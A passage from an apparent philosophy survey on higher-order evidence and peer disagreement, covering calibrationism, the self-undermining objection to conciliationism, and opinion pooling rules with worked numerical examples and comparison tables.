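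Some philosophers reject the clock case because they think a rational person can't be unsure what her evidence is or what it supports. Lasonen-Aarnio rejects Elga's principle because she thinks it still assumes too much self-knowledge. Christensen objects that the principle makes you defer to any theory of rationality you think might be true. For example, you might give a small credence to the theory that it is rational to believe whatever makes you happy. Even if that theory were true, the beliefs it recommended would be no guide to how much fuel was in the tank. Christensen concludes that we should aim for beliefs we expect to be accurate rather than ones we expect to be rational.

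### Matching your confidence to your reliability

Calibrationism is the view that your confidence in a conclusion should match your expected reliability in reaching it. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, discusses but does not defend a version called the Calibration Rule. It says that if you conclude that p from some evidence, your credence in p should equal your prior expected reliability about p. Your reliability is your tendency to get the right answer, and your expected reliability is an average over the levels you think possible. If you think you are equally likely to be 50 or 70 per cent reliable, your expected reliability is 60 per cent.

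Under this rule, Aisha should have a credence of 0.5 and Anton 0.6. The rule also agrees with the equal weight view about peers who disagree over a yes-or-no question, as Schoenfield (2015) points out in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*. To get these results, you have to estimate your reliability without relying on the reasoning in question, as Independence requires.

Sliwa and Horowitz object that the rule leaves out the original evidence. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna has the same medical evidence and gets the same warning from the chef, but wrongly concludes that dose A is right. Under the Calibration Rule, Anton should have a credence of 0.6 in B and Anna 0.6 in A, and both would be fully rational. The problem remains without the warning. Someone who is normally 80 per cent reliable could misread evidence that strongly supports a claim as evidence against it, and the rule would make it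 rational for her to be 80 per cent confident that the claim is false.

Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose Evidential Calibration, the principle that your expected reliability should determine your credence in whichever conclusion your first-order evidence actually supports. On this principle, Anna should have a credence of 0.6 in B, the dose she rejected.

Schoenfield thinks that neither version is acceptable. White's rule makes it too easy to be rational. Kelly made a similar complaint about two mistaken peers who split the difference. Evidential Calibration avoids this problem but is hard to motivate. Anna has concluded that A is right and has learned that doctors in her state are right 60 per cent of the time, and it is hard to see how that could lead her to be 60 per cent confident of B. Aisha's case can't help us choose between the two versions, because a credence of 0.5 in one answer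 is also a credence of 0.5 in the other. Evidential Calibration seems better for assessing Anna from the outside, but White's rule seems to give her better advice.

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, applies the idea to degrees of confidence. Suppose you witnessed a murder and are 95 per cent confident that John did it. You then learn that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If the claims that witnesses like you are 95 per cent sure of turn out to be true only 70 per cent of the time, your confidence should fall to 70 per cent. Roush calls her rule Re-Cal:

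P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = n and PR(q | P_old(q) = n) = z) = z

Here n is your present confidence in q, PR is objective probability, and z is how likely q is to be true given that you are confident of it to degree n. Roush bases the rule on the Principal Principle, the widely accepted view that your credence in a claim should match what you take its objective probability to be. If you learn that you tend to be underconfident, the rule requires you to become more confident.

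Lawyers have long tried to get juries to make this kind of correction. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) treat higher-order defeat as the main goal of cross-examination and examine which philosophical accounts of defeat fit different cases where it succeeds.

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of ignoring how likely a claim was to begin with. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a certain disease, and that you are 90 per cent reliable at diagnosing it, whether or not the patient has it. You conclude that a patient has the disease. If you put your 90 per cent reliability into the Calibration Rule, your credence should be 0.9. Bayes' theorem gives a very different answer, where p is the claim that the patient has the disease and r is your reliability:

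P(p | you conclude p) = P(p) × r / [P(p) × r + (1 − P(p)) × (1 − r)]

= 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.08

Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and you correctly diagnose 90 of them. You also diagnose it in 990 of the 9,900 who don't have it, so only 90 of your 1,080 positive diagnoses are right.

This is a decisive objection to the simple version of the rule. A calibrationist can avoid it by defining reliability as your chance of being right given that you have concluded p, which in this example is 0.08. Roush already defines z in a similar way. But then the rule is no longer a shortcut, because to work out how reliable you are, you need to know how likely p was beforehand.

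The formula also qualifies the usual verdict about hypoxia. Schoenfield notes in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) that if r is 0.5, your credence goes back to what it was before you looked at the evidence. So Aisha should drop to 0.5 only if that was her credence before she read her gauges. If she remembered filling the tank and began at 0.8, she should return to 0.8.

### Two standards, or one that nobody can meet

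Several philosophers think Aisha does something right by holding firm and something else right by losing confidence. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, while the best plan to make may be to leave at 10.

For Aisha, the best plan to follow is to believe what her readings support, which has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.01. But if she makes this plan and has hypoxia, she will misread the evidence half the time and end up 99 per cent confident of the wrong answer. Her expected inaccuracy is then about 0.49, compared with 0.25 if she plans to lower her confidence to 0.5. This explains how a warning can predictably mislead a perfect reasoner and still be worth heeding for anyone who may not be one. Horowitz objects that the best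 plan to make might be to have a sandwich before reasoning, which doesn't look like a requirement of rationality. The best plan might also differ from person to person.

Worsnip instead distinguishes between responding to your evidence and being coherent. If Aisha splits levels, she believes everything her evidence supports but is incoherent. She can become coherent by losing confidence that she has enough fuel, but then she no longer believes everything her evidence supports.

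Christensen thinks there is only one standard and that its requirements conflict. Aisha should believe what her evidence entails, and she should also lose confidence when she has good reason to distrust her reasoning. She can't do both, so she is in an epistemic dilemma. Christensen still thinks losing confidence is her best option. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it best. If a further rule ranks the two requirements, we are back to the series of rankings that either never ends or ends in a rule no evidence can defeat.

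Whiting has a different worry about dilemmas. Calling someone irrational is a criticism, and it seems unfair to criticise Aisha for failing to do the impossible. He also wonders how much it helps to have two standards, since she still can't meet both.

### Defeat and Bayesian updating

Schoenfield (2025) asks why higher-order defeat fits so badly with Bayesianism. Bayesians say you should update by conditionalisation, which means when you learn something, your new credence in a claim should be your old credence in it given what you have learned. Before boarding, Aisha should be confident that she would have enough fuel given certain readings on her gauges. She should be just as confident given those readings and a fact about the state of her brain, because that fact doesn't affect how much fuel the readings indicate. If she updates by conditionalisation, she will therefore stay confident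 after the warning.

Bayesians have no such trouble with a faulty thermometer. You treat its reading as evidence, and if you learn that it is no better than chance, you return to the credence you had before you read it. Schoenfield considers whether Aisha could treat her own reasoning in the same way:

1. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that her readings support having enough fuel.
2. She does the calculation, notices that she has concluded that they do, and becomes more confident that they do.
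3. She learns about the hypoxia and returns to 0.5.

The problem comes from the first step. If it is rational for Aisha to be evenly divided about what her readings support, then a principle like Elga's requires her to have a credence of 0.5, given those readings, that she has enough fuel. But then the readings alone support neither answer. If Aisha realises this, she can't go on to judge that they support having enough fuel, so the second step never happens.

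Schoenfield's tentative solution is that Aisha is unsure about her own reflective credences, not about what is rational. Her reflective credences are the ones she would express after careful thought, while her instantaneous credences are the ones she would express without time to think. She is unsure what her reflective credences are until she does the calculation. She normally trusts them, but not when she is short of oxygen.

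The warning then changes her reflective credences too, because careful thought on the plane can no longer convince her that she has enough fuel. This change doesn't follow the Bayesian rule, but Schoenfield doesn't find that mysterious. She compares it to defining someone's opinions as the ones they would have after reading every piece of paper within reach. Those opinions would change if somebody moved a newspaper, even though the person had learned nothing. Julia Staffel takes a related approach in a 2025 book, distinguishing attitudes that settle a question from those you hold while still working on it.

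Schoenfield offers her proposal as a sketch of what real people do when they abandon a belief, not as a theory of ideal rationality. It therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved if Christensen is right that even a flawless reasoner can get misleading evidence that she is impaired.

The conflict with Bayesianism might also arise in many cases besides those of pilots and drugged doctors. Brian Hedden and Dorst have argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. For example, if you are already fairly confident of a claim, you should expect any evidence you get to support it, so just getting some evidence gives you information about what it supports. If Bayesian updating fails for all higher-order evidence, it would therefore fail almost everywhere. In a conference talk, Elmitt (2026) replied that this argument conflates two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that once we separate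 them, we can accept Hedden and Dorst's observation without expecting widespread violations of the Bayesian rules.

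## Whether conciliationism undermines itself

People can disagree about conciliationism itself, just as they can about restaurant bills and diagnoses. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines Connie, who thinks hard about disagreement and becomes 99 per cent confident of conciliationism. She then talks to Steadman, who is as good a philosopher as she is and just as confident of a steadfast view. They go through all the arguments, and neither changes the other's mind. Because she is a conciliationist, Connie lowers her credence in conciliationism to about 0.5.

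Many able epistemologists reject conciliationism, so real conciliationists are in much the same position. Critics have drawn three conclusions from this:

- Nobody can reasonably believe conciliationism today.
- Conciliationism gives inconsistent instructions, so it must be false.
- Conciliationists can never settle on an opinion about their own view, because they will keep giving it up and taking it back.

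### The endless loop

Connie's credence in conciliationism should be 0.5 if conciliationism is right, but she should have ignored Steadman and stayed at 0.99 if the steadfast view is right. She thinks the two views are about equally likely, so it seems natural to average their recommendations, which gives about 0.75. But she now thinks conciliationism is much more likely than the steadfast view, so she should give its recommendation more weight, which lowers her credence to about 0.62. Because she is then less sure of conciliationism, she has to raise her credence again, and so on.

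The swings get smaller each time, though, and Matt Weiner worked out where they stop. Suppose Connie was at first certain of conciliationism and Steadman was certain that it was false. If c is the credence she settles on, then:

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

The solution is 2/3.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, describes a loop that takes Connie's credence to zero. After she moves to 0.5, Steadman still disagrees with her, so she should split the difference again and move to 0.25, and keep going until she agrees with him. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, seems right to reply that Connie has already taken Steadman's opinion into account and shouldn't move again, just as you shouldn't change your mind again after reading the same newspaper a second time.

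Christensen has doubts about the averaging. The more likely Connie thinks conciliationism is to be true, the more weight she gives to its recommendation that she doubt it. Weintraub finds this odd but harmless, since conciliationism applies to every disputed claim, including itself. The loop isn't a serious threat in either case, because Connie can stop at two thirds if averaging is the right method, and the loop never starts if it isn't, since conciliationism doesn't itself require averaging.

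### The consumer magazine

The charge of inconsistency comes from Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*. In a passage that Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, quotes, Elga imagines that the magazine *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X. It also tells them that *Consumer Reports* is worthless and that they should trust *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all this advice. Elga thinks conciliationism has the same fault:

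1. A method for forming beliefs is incoherent if it recommends two incompatible responses to the same evidence.
2. A method does this if it ever recommends a competing method over itself, because it then recommends its own response directly and the competitor's response indirectly.
3. When enough able people reject conciliationism, it recommends moving towards a competing method.
4. So conciliationism is incoherent.

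In Weatherson's example, Apollo and Telemachus have heard the same rumours about whether an injured baseball player will play tonight. Apollo's credence that the player will is 0.7, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo accepts the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. Then Telemachus and another friend, Tom, tell him they favour the right-reasons view. Apollo regards them as peers, so his credence in the equal weight view also falls to 0.5. He now thinks there is an even chance that he should have stayed at 0.7, which suggests a compromise of 0.6, but the equal weight view still requires exactly 0.5.

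This problem would remain even if every critic came to accept conciliationism. Elga's argument only requires that able people *could* reject it, since a coherent method has to give consistent advice in every possible situation. He concluded that conciliatory views "stand refuted".

The argument has a gap at the third step. Conciliationism requires Apollo to doubt conciliationism, but it doesn't require him to change his mind about the baseball player as a result. He could have a credence of 0.5 in both claims and still obey the view completely. As Littlejohn points out, people can do what utilitarianism recommends without having any opinion about utilitarianism. To get an inconsistency, Elga needs a bridge principle, which links your opinions about how to form beliefs to what you should believe about everything else.

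Conciliationists can't simply reject all such principles. On the usual account, Apollo should give up his 0.7 because Telemachus has given him a reason to doubt that 0.7 was the rational response to the rumours. Weatherson argues that Apollo could have stayed at 0.7 if this kind of doubt needn't affect his credence. So conciliationists seem to need a bridge principle to motivate their view, and Elga can use the same principle against it.

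### Minimal Humility

Christensen's best evidence that Elga's argument must go wrong somewhere is Minimal Humility, a principle much weaker than conciliationism. It requires you to lose confidence in a hasty conclusion if many smarter people have studied the question carefully and all independently rejected your conclusion.

Minimal Humility is very hard to deny, but if Elga's argument refutes conciliationism, it refutes Minimal Humility too. Suppose you spend ten minutes thinking about Minimal Humility, accept it, and then learn that a crowd of smarter people has rejected it. The principle now requires you to doubt it. Bryan Frances makes the same point about any principle that tells you to withhold belief under certain conditions and could itself meet those conditions. For example, you should lose confidence in a philosophical view if you learn that someone has brainwashed you into holding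 it, even if the view is about brainwashing.

Weintraub objects that conciliationists still have to find the mistake in the argument. That is a fair request, but we can know that an argument is mistaken before we know where the mistake is, as with a supposed proof that 1 = 2. Minimal Humility is therefore a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It also helps with the loop, which could start in the same way if a crowd of experts rejected Minimal Humility. It does not answer the charge that nobody can reasonably believe conciliationism today, because many able epistemologists have rejected conciliationism, while no such crowd has rejected Minimal Humility.

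### Exempting the view from itself

Elga proposes being conciliatory about almost everything, but not about how to respond to disagreement. This looks like special pleading. He illustrates this worry by imagining that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row, and that a reader complains that it isn't holding itself to its usual standards. Elga thinks the exception is justified because any fundamental rule has to be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent.

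Weintraub replies that a magazine can rank itself first only if it comes first in its own tests, and that conciliationism fails its own test whenever enough peers reject it. Christensen adds that he would have to reach Elga's modified view by the same kind of fallible reasoning he uses on any other philosophical question. He says he has no reason to think that he reasons especially well about this one, or that he is the one who happened to get it right.

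Weatherson thinks Elga exempts the wrong beliefs. Suppose everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. Ann thinks there are four pieces of fruit in it, and Bob thinks there are five. Two philosophers disagree about how Ann should respond to Bob. On Elga's view, Ann should partly defer to Bob, but the philosopher who is right about disagreement should ignore the other. Yet Ann's evidence obviously settles her question, and the philosophers' question is difficult.

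Others have tried to justify the exemption differently. Tomas Bogardus thinks we can just see that the equal weight view is true, but many able philosophers have considered it and it doesn't seem true to them. John Pittard argues that conciliationists can't fully defer to a steadfast opponent. Suppose Connie, a conciliationist, disagrees with Steadman, who thinks people should hold firm. If she lowers her credence in conciliationism, she defers to his opinion but not to his way of reasoning, and holding firm would do the reverse. Pittard concludes that holding firm is just as deferential, so she may do it.

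Simon Blessenohl objects that this exemption is still arbitrary, because the reasons for being conciliatory don't support Pittard's kind of deference. Weintraub also doubts that the two options are equally deferential. If Connie holds firm, she reasons as Steadman would on one occasion, but for every later disagreement she keeps a policy that he rejects. This strong objection makes self-exemption look more like a steadfast view about one favoured topic.

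### Following a rule that you doubt

Another option is for Connie to doubt conciliationism but go on following it. Littlejohn defends this by arguing that Elga needs two assumptions that conflict. The first is that disagreement can make it rational to believe you should follow a rival method. The second is a bridge principle that you shouldn't believe this while failing to follow the rival. Titelbaum used a similar ban on akrasia to argue that nobody can rationally believe that rationality forbids what it requires. So if conciliationism is true and the bridge principle holds, disagreement can't make it rational to believe you should follow a rival. Elga can't assume that it can without assuming that conciliationism is false.

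This works against the idea that Apollo could be rationally converted to the right-reasons view. But Elga seems to need only that Apollo becomes unsure, which a ban on akrasia less clearly rules out.

Knoks, in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*, tests the charge of inconsistency against conciliationism with a formal model in which arguments can defeat each other. In his example, you believe in free will and in conciliationism, but your friend Milo denies free will and your friend Evelyn rejects conciliationism. If you drop conciliationism because Evelyn disagrees, you are relying on conciliationism, so your argument defeats both itself and your case for conciliationism. In the model, you keep neither belief, and no contradiction follows.

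Knoks admits it looks odd to give up free will because of a principle you no longer believe. He thinks the right response depends on details missing from the story. If you are much more confident in your argument for free will than in your reasons for thinking that you and Milo really disagree, you can keep your belief. The model is good evidence that conciliationism alone is consistent, but it can't show that the bridge principle, which makes the result look odd, is false.

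Christensen answered in 2013 that Connie faces a dilemma like the pilot Aisha's. Connie can't both take full account of evidence that she has made a mistake and make her beliefs fit her views about what is rational, but this doesn't show that either ideal is wrong. Jason Decker objects that defenders of the right-reasons view could say the same. They could admit that ignoring a peer violates an ideal, and add that following the original evidence matters more.

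In a 2021 paper, Christensen went further and argued that Connie can be rational even though the combination is akratic. Suppose a philosopher she regards as her superior thinks deferring to others is irrational because it sacrifices intellectual autonomy. His opinion gives her a reason to doubt that splitting the difference is rational, but no reason to think it will make her beliefs less accurate. If she cares about accuracy, she can keep splitting the difference. This also helps with Weatherson's challenge, because Apollo can move towards Telemachus out of doubt about his own accuracy, whatever he thinks about the nature of rationality.

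Weintraub's best objection is about two conciliationists who disagree over how far to move toward a peer's opinion. One thinks the peer's opinion should get equal weight, and the other thinks it should get a weight of only 0.2. Both care only about accuracy, so neither can dismiss the other's view as being about something else. This is a problem for any view that specifies an exact amount, but less of a problem for the general claim that you should lose some confidence, which both accept.

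Weintraub prefers to settle the dispute about the rule first, just as you should check your brakes before you drive. Once Apollo has revised his confidence in the equal weight view, he should use the revised rule for baseball, and the original instruction to move to 0.5 no longer applies. This removes the inconsistency but leads to a problem that Weatherson had pointed out. If Apollo moves only from 0.7 to 0.6, he has gone just a quarter of the way towards Telemachus, and the examples that made the equal weight view attractive don't support such a small move.

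### Defending a view without believing it

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can reasonably believe conciliationism today, but this doesn't show that the view is false. Evidence can be misleading, and many truths are unreasonable to believe at a given time. In *Disagreement and Defeat*, Littlejohn argues that self-defeat shows at most that conciliationism is unreasonable to believe now. Christensen once hoped that good arguments would eventually produce a consensus, after which everyone could reasonably believe the view.

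In the meantime, conciliationists have trouble defending their view. In Weatherson's story, Tom tells Apollo not to defend the equal weight view in public, because a credence of 0.5 is too low to assert anything. Frances suggests treating conciliationism as a rule of thumb that is at least close to the truth, but Christensen points out that its critics also deny that it is close to the truth.

William Fleisher answers that you can endorse a theory without believing it. Endorsing a theory means committing to develop and defend it while inquiry continues. Scientists often do this with new theories that they know are likely to turn out false, and research as a whole may go better if different people pursue different theories. Sanford Goldberg and Zach Barnett have also proposed attitudes short of belief that philosophers can take towards their views. Elizabeth Jackson objects that Fleisher's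 account makes it irrational for philosophers to believe their controversial views and allows someone to endorse incompatible theories in different contexts. She thinks philosophers can keep their beliefs and lower only their credences.

Endorsement explains how Connie can sincerely write papers defending conciliationism, but not why she should set her own credences by it, since endorsing a theory about toasters wouldn't by itself be a reason to buy a toaster.

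Weintraub is more hopeful, because a credence of 2/3 may be enough for belief. However, Connie reaches 2/3 only if she starts out certain, and Weintraub herself thinks a conciliationist should be less than certain of any philosophical view. If Connie starts at 0.8, the same method takes her to about 0.57, which is enough to lean towards conciliationism but hardly enough to believe it.

### Dixon's argument that no reply can work

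In *No Hope for Conciliationism*, Dixon argues that conciliationists can't use any of these replies. By conciliationism's own standards, a reply is an adequate defense only if peers don't dispute it. But philosophers dispute almost everything, and every reply so far has critics, many of them conciliationists. Dixon concludes that all current and future replies almost certainly fail by those standards.

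Dixon accepts that this doesn't directly show that conciliationism is false. He adds the principle that you should disbelieve a theory if you aren't justified in believing it and have good reason to think you almost certainly never will be. He concludes that everyone should reject conciliationism.

The argument's first claim, that a consistent conciliationist shouldn't be confident in any of these replies, is persuasive. But she shouldn't be confident in Elga's objection or Dixon's either, since philosophers dispute those too. So she remains unsure about conciliationism.

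The added principle is much less plausible. Steadfastness is just as controversial as conciliationism, so according to conciliationism, nobody will ever be justified in believing either one. The principle would then require a conciliationist to disbelieve both, even though on Dixon's definitions one of them has to be true.

### Whether rival views have the same problem

Christensen argues that Elga's objection applies to every view on which disagreement can lower your confidence, including the total-evidence and justificationist views. Kelly, who defends the total-evidence view, thinks that even a mathematician with a sound proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, and his own arguments about disagreement are surely no more secure than a proof. Lackey, who defends the justificationist view, can ignore Harry's denial that 2+2=4 because her belief is so well justified,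 but she can't claim that much justification for a controversial theory in epistemology. Both views may require smaller changes in confidence than the equal weight view, but Elga's argument works with changes of any size.

Weintraub thinks only two views avoid calling for their own rejection: the view that disagreement never matters, which perhaps nobody holds, and the right-reasons view. Littlejohn doubts that even the right-reasons view avoids this. He imagines graduate students confined to Rochester who have come across evidence for the equal weight view and none against it. If they should believe what their evidence supports, they should reject the right-reasons view even if it is true. Titelbaum would deny that they could rationally reject it, but he would have to rely on the fixed point thesis, which Field disputes.

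## Combining many people's probabilities

Any view on which other people's opinions should affect yours needs a way to determine what credence you should end up with. Splitting the difference is the simplest of several opinion pooling rules, which are formulas for combining several people's credences into one. These rules can give very different results for the same credences.

### Three pooling rules

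Suppose you have a credence of p in some claim and a peer has a credence of q. Linear averaging takes the ordinary mean:

new credence = (p + q) / 2

Geometric pooling multiplies the two credences and takes the square root. It does the same with the credences that the claim is false, and then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1:

new credence = √(pq) / [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a multiplicative rule that leaves out the square roots. George Boole had used the same formula in 1857 for combining testimony:

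new credence = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The last two rules are easier to follow in terms of odds. For credences of 0.7 and 0.9, the odds are 7 to 3 and 9 to 1. The multiplicative rule multiplies the odds, which gives 21 to 1, or a credence of about 0.95. Geometric pooling takes the square root of that product, which gives about 4.6 to 1, or 0.82. The linear average is 0.80.

All three rules extend to larger groups. With n people, you divide the sum of their credences by n, take the nth root of the product of their odds, or multiply all their odds.

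### How agreement can raise confidence

Two people who independently reach the same answer should often end up more confident than either was before, and only the multiplicative rule allows this. In an example from Christensen, a doctor has a credence of 0.97 that the drug dose she worked out is correct, and an equally good colleague has a credence of 0.96 in the same dose. The multiplicative rule raises both credences to about 0.998.

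A Bayesian can explain this by treating the colleague's credence as evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of her reporting q if the claim is true) / (chance of her reporting q if it is false)

If she is any good at her job, she is more likely to report 0.96 when the dose is right than when it is wrong. The fraction is therefore greater than 1, and her report should raise your confidence, however high it already was. The multiplicative rule gives the same answer as this formula when the fraction equals q/(1 − q). For q = 0.96, this means she is 24 times as likely to report 0.96 when the dose is right as when it is wrong.

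Easwaran and colleagues think you should use the full Bayesian formula if you can, but that people usually can't, because it requires an opinion in advance about how likely every possible report is. With two yes-or-no questions and two peers who round their credences to the nearest tenth, you would have to consider more than 300,000 possibilities. They offer the multiplicative rule as a shortcut.

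Under the shortcut, someone with a credence of 0.5 adopts their peer's credence completely and has no effect on it. If you have a credence of 0.4 and your peer has 0.9, you both end up at about 0.86, so you move much further than she does. Easwaran and colleagues still count this as equal weight, because the result would be the same if you and your peer swapped credences. They suspect that philosophers have equated equal weight with averaging because most of their examples are symmetrical. For example, if one peer has a credence of 0.8 and the other has 0.2, all three rules give 0.5.

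### Counting the same evidence twice

The multiplicative rule goes wrong when people base their opinions on the same evidence. Suppose three friends in Southern California each have a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny, only because they all know that 80 per cent of days there are sunny. Multiplying their odds counts that statistic three times and gives 64 to 1, or a credence of about 0.98.

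Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the shared odds once for each person after the first. Here the shared odds are 4 to 1, so the friends divide 64 by 16 and stay at 0.8. If each of them then checks a different forecast and arrives at 0.9, the combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 / 16, or about 46 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.98. This is reasonable because they now have three separate pieces of evidence.

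Geometric pooling suits people who have all their information in common, because if everyone's probability is 0.8, the pooled probability is also 0.8. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the choice of pooling rule depends on whether people's probabilities come from shared or private information. But agreement can be informative even when people share all their information. Two friends who add up the same restaurant bill have the same evidence, but if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, their agreement should make them more confident.

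It also matters which question you pool opinions about. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people have drawn a coin that is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time, and each has a credence of 0.6 that it will land heads on the next toss. If they combine these credences by multiplying the odds, they get 0.69, which is higher than the chance of heads on either kind of coin. They should instead pool their opinions about which coin they have. Each has a credence of 0.6 that it is the biased one, so multiplying the odds raises that credence to 0.69 and their credence in heads to only about 0.62.

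When you pool opinions about chances with someone in this way, the multiplicative rule in effect adds their evidence to yours. Franz Dietrich proved this, and Pettigrew and Weisberg build on his proof in *Updating on the evidence of others*. For example, suppose you and a friend both start with no idea how biased a coin is. You see 7 heads in 10 tosses, and your friend sees 6 heads in 10 different tosses. If you multiply your credence in each possible bias by your friend's and rescale the results, you will believe exactly what you would have believed after seeing all 20 tosses.

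The same method is necessary when a question has more than two answers. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either 8 or 9 April, with equal probability. If you consider only whether it is 8 April, Alice's credence is 0.5, so the yes-or-no formula leaves you at 1 in 365. If you multiply your credence by hers for each day of the year, you correctly end up with 0.5 for each of the two days.

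### Meeting people in a different order

Another problem with averaging is that your final credence can depend on the order in which you meet people. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, imagines that Anna has a credence of 0.5 that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit*. If she first meets Claire, whose credence is 0.9, she moves to 0.7. When she then meets Beccy, whose credence is 0.1, she moves to 0.4. If she meets Beccy first, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. She hears the same two opinions either way, and neither affects how she should interpret the other, so it is hard to see why the order should matter.

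The order matters because Anna averages the earlier opinions more often. The last person's opinion ends up with a weight of a half, while the first person's opinion and Anna's original one get a quarter each. The order still matters if she gives her own opinion extra weight. If she counts it twice as heavily as each friend's, she ends up at either 0.46 or 0.54, depending on whom she meets first.

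Anna could instead average all three original opinions at once, which gives 0.5. To do this, she has to remember everyone she has consulted and what she thought before she consulted them. Gardiner points out that Anna also needs to know whom her friends have consulted. If Claire has already talked to Beccy, Beccy's opinion is part of Claire's, and Anna will count it twice. Gardiner thinks this makes conciliationism much less like our ordinary practice, and so less intuitive.

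That is a fair objection to the claim that averaging is common sense, but every pooling rule needs some of this information. Suppose your credence is 0.8, and two peers who each began at 0.6 have conferred and moved to 0.69. Under the multiplicative rule, your credence should rise to 0.9, but it will rise to about 0.95 if you treat their new opinions as independent.

The multiplicative rule solves the problem of order, since multiplying in any order gives the same result. Anna ends up at 0.5 whichever friend she meets first. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, think this is a strong reason to prefer the rule. Changing your mind about one claim usually changes your opinions on others. If a columnist persuades you that a recession is likely, for example, you will also expect more unemployment. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, on a standard account of how such changes spread,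 the multiplicative rule is the only standard rule under which the order of consulting peers never matters.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, shows that averaging doesn't commute with conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence. This means that the result can depend on which you do first. Suppose two friends know that a coin is either fair or always lands heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it always lands heads, and the other has 0.2. If they compare opinions first, they both move to 0.5. They then see the coin land heads, which doubles the odds that it always does and takes them to about 0.67. If they see the toss first, they move to about 0.89 and 0.33, which average to about 0.61.

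The two results differ because the toss is also evidence about the friends. The first friend had given heads a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.6, so the toss supports the first friend's judgment. If they average after the toss and still give both opinions equal weight, they ignore that support. They would get 0.67 if they gave the first friend a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. A defender of averaging could avoid the problem by adjusting the weights this way, but would then have to stop giving peers equal weight as soon as new evidence favored one of them.

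Geometric pooling gives 0.67 whether the friends compare probabilities before or after seeing the toss. The multiplicative rule gives 0.67 if they compare first, but 0.80 if they both see the toss first, because it then counts the toss twice. It still gives 0.67 if only one of them sees the toss before they compare, or if they correct for the shared evidence.

| Case | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
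|---|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Start at 0.5, meet 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Start at 0.5, meet 0.1, then 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Wilson's coin: compare, then both see heads | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Wilson's coin: both see heads, then compare | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

### What "equal weight" means

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show how hard it is to state the equal weight view precisely if it means averaging. We can put their main example in terms of a party to which Ann and Ben may come. Two peers have these credences:

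| Who comes | First peer | Second peer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Only Ann | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Only Ben | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Both peers think that Ben is less likely to come if Ann does. The first peer's credence that Ben will come is 0.40, or 0.33 if Ann comes. The second's is 0.70, or 0.69 if Ann comes. After they average, their credence that Ben will come is 0.55, but 0.59 if Ann comes, so averaging has reversed an opinion they shared. The order matters here too, because if they learn that Ann is coming before they average, their credence that Ben will come is 0.51 instead of 0.59.

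Averaging also causes a problem if they regard each other as peers on only some of these possibilities. Suppose they average their credences for the first two rows of the table and leave the rest unchanged. The first peer's credences will then add up to 1.25 and the second's to 0.75. To make them add up to 1, each must also change some credences on which they don't regard the other as a peer.

Jehle and Fitelson also consider weaker rules that only require peers to come close to splitting the difference. These rules can avoid the conflicts, but in the party example they have to allow some credences to end up more than 0.06 from the midpoint. They also can't guarantee both that the peers end up agreeing exactly and that they move equally far. A defender of the equal weight view has to choose between these two guarantees, though both seem to be part of what "equal weight" means.

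These objections to averaging are serious, but they don't refute every form of the equal weight view. Wilson notes that Elga's formula amounts to conditionalizing on the circumstances of the disagreement, but thinks Elga is also committed to averaging. Instead of averaging, a conciliationist could accept Easwaran and colleagues' test, that swapping the peers' credences should make no difference. In a reply to Jehle and Fitelson, McCutcheon shows that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special cases. In *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, Weber (2021) argues that conditionalization can't capture how disagreement should change your beliefs at all.

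### Aumann's theorem

Pooling rules tell people how to respond to each other's credences. Aumann's agreement theorem instead says when ideal Bayesians can't have different credences at all. It makes three assumptions:

- The people started with the same prior probabilities.
- Each has updated by conditionalization on whatever they have learned since.
- Their present credences in the claim are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

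If all three assumptions hold, everyone must have the same credence in the claim, even if they have learned very different things and haven't told each other what they learned.

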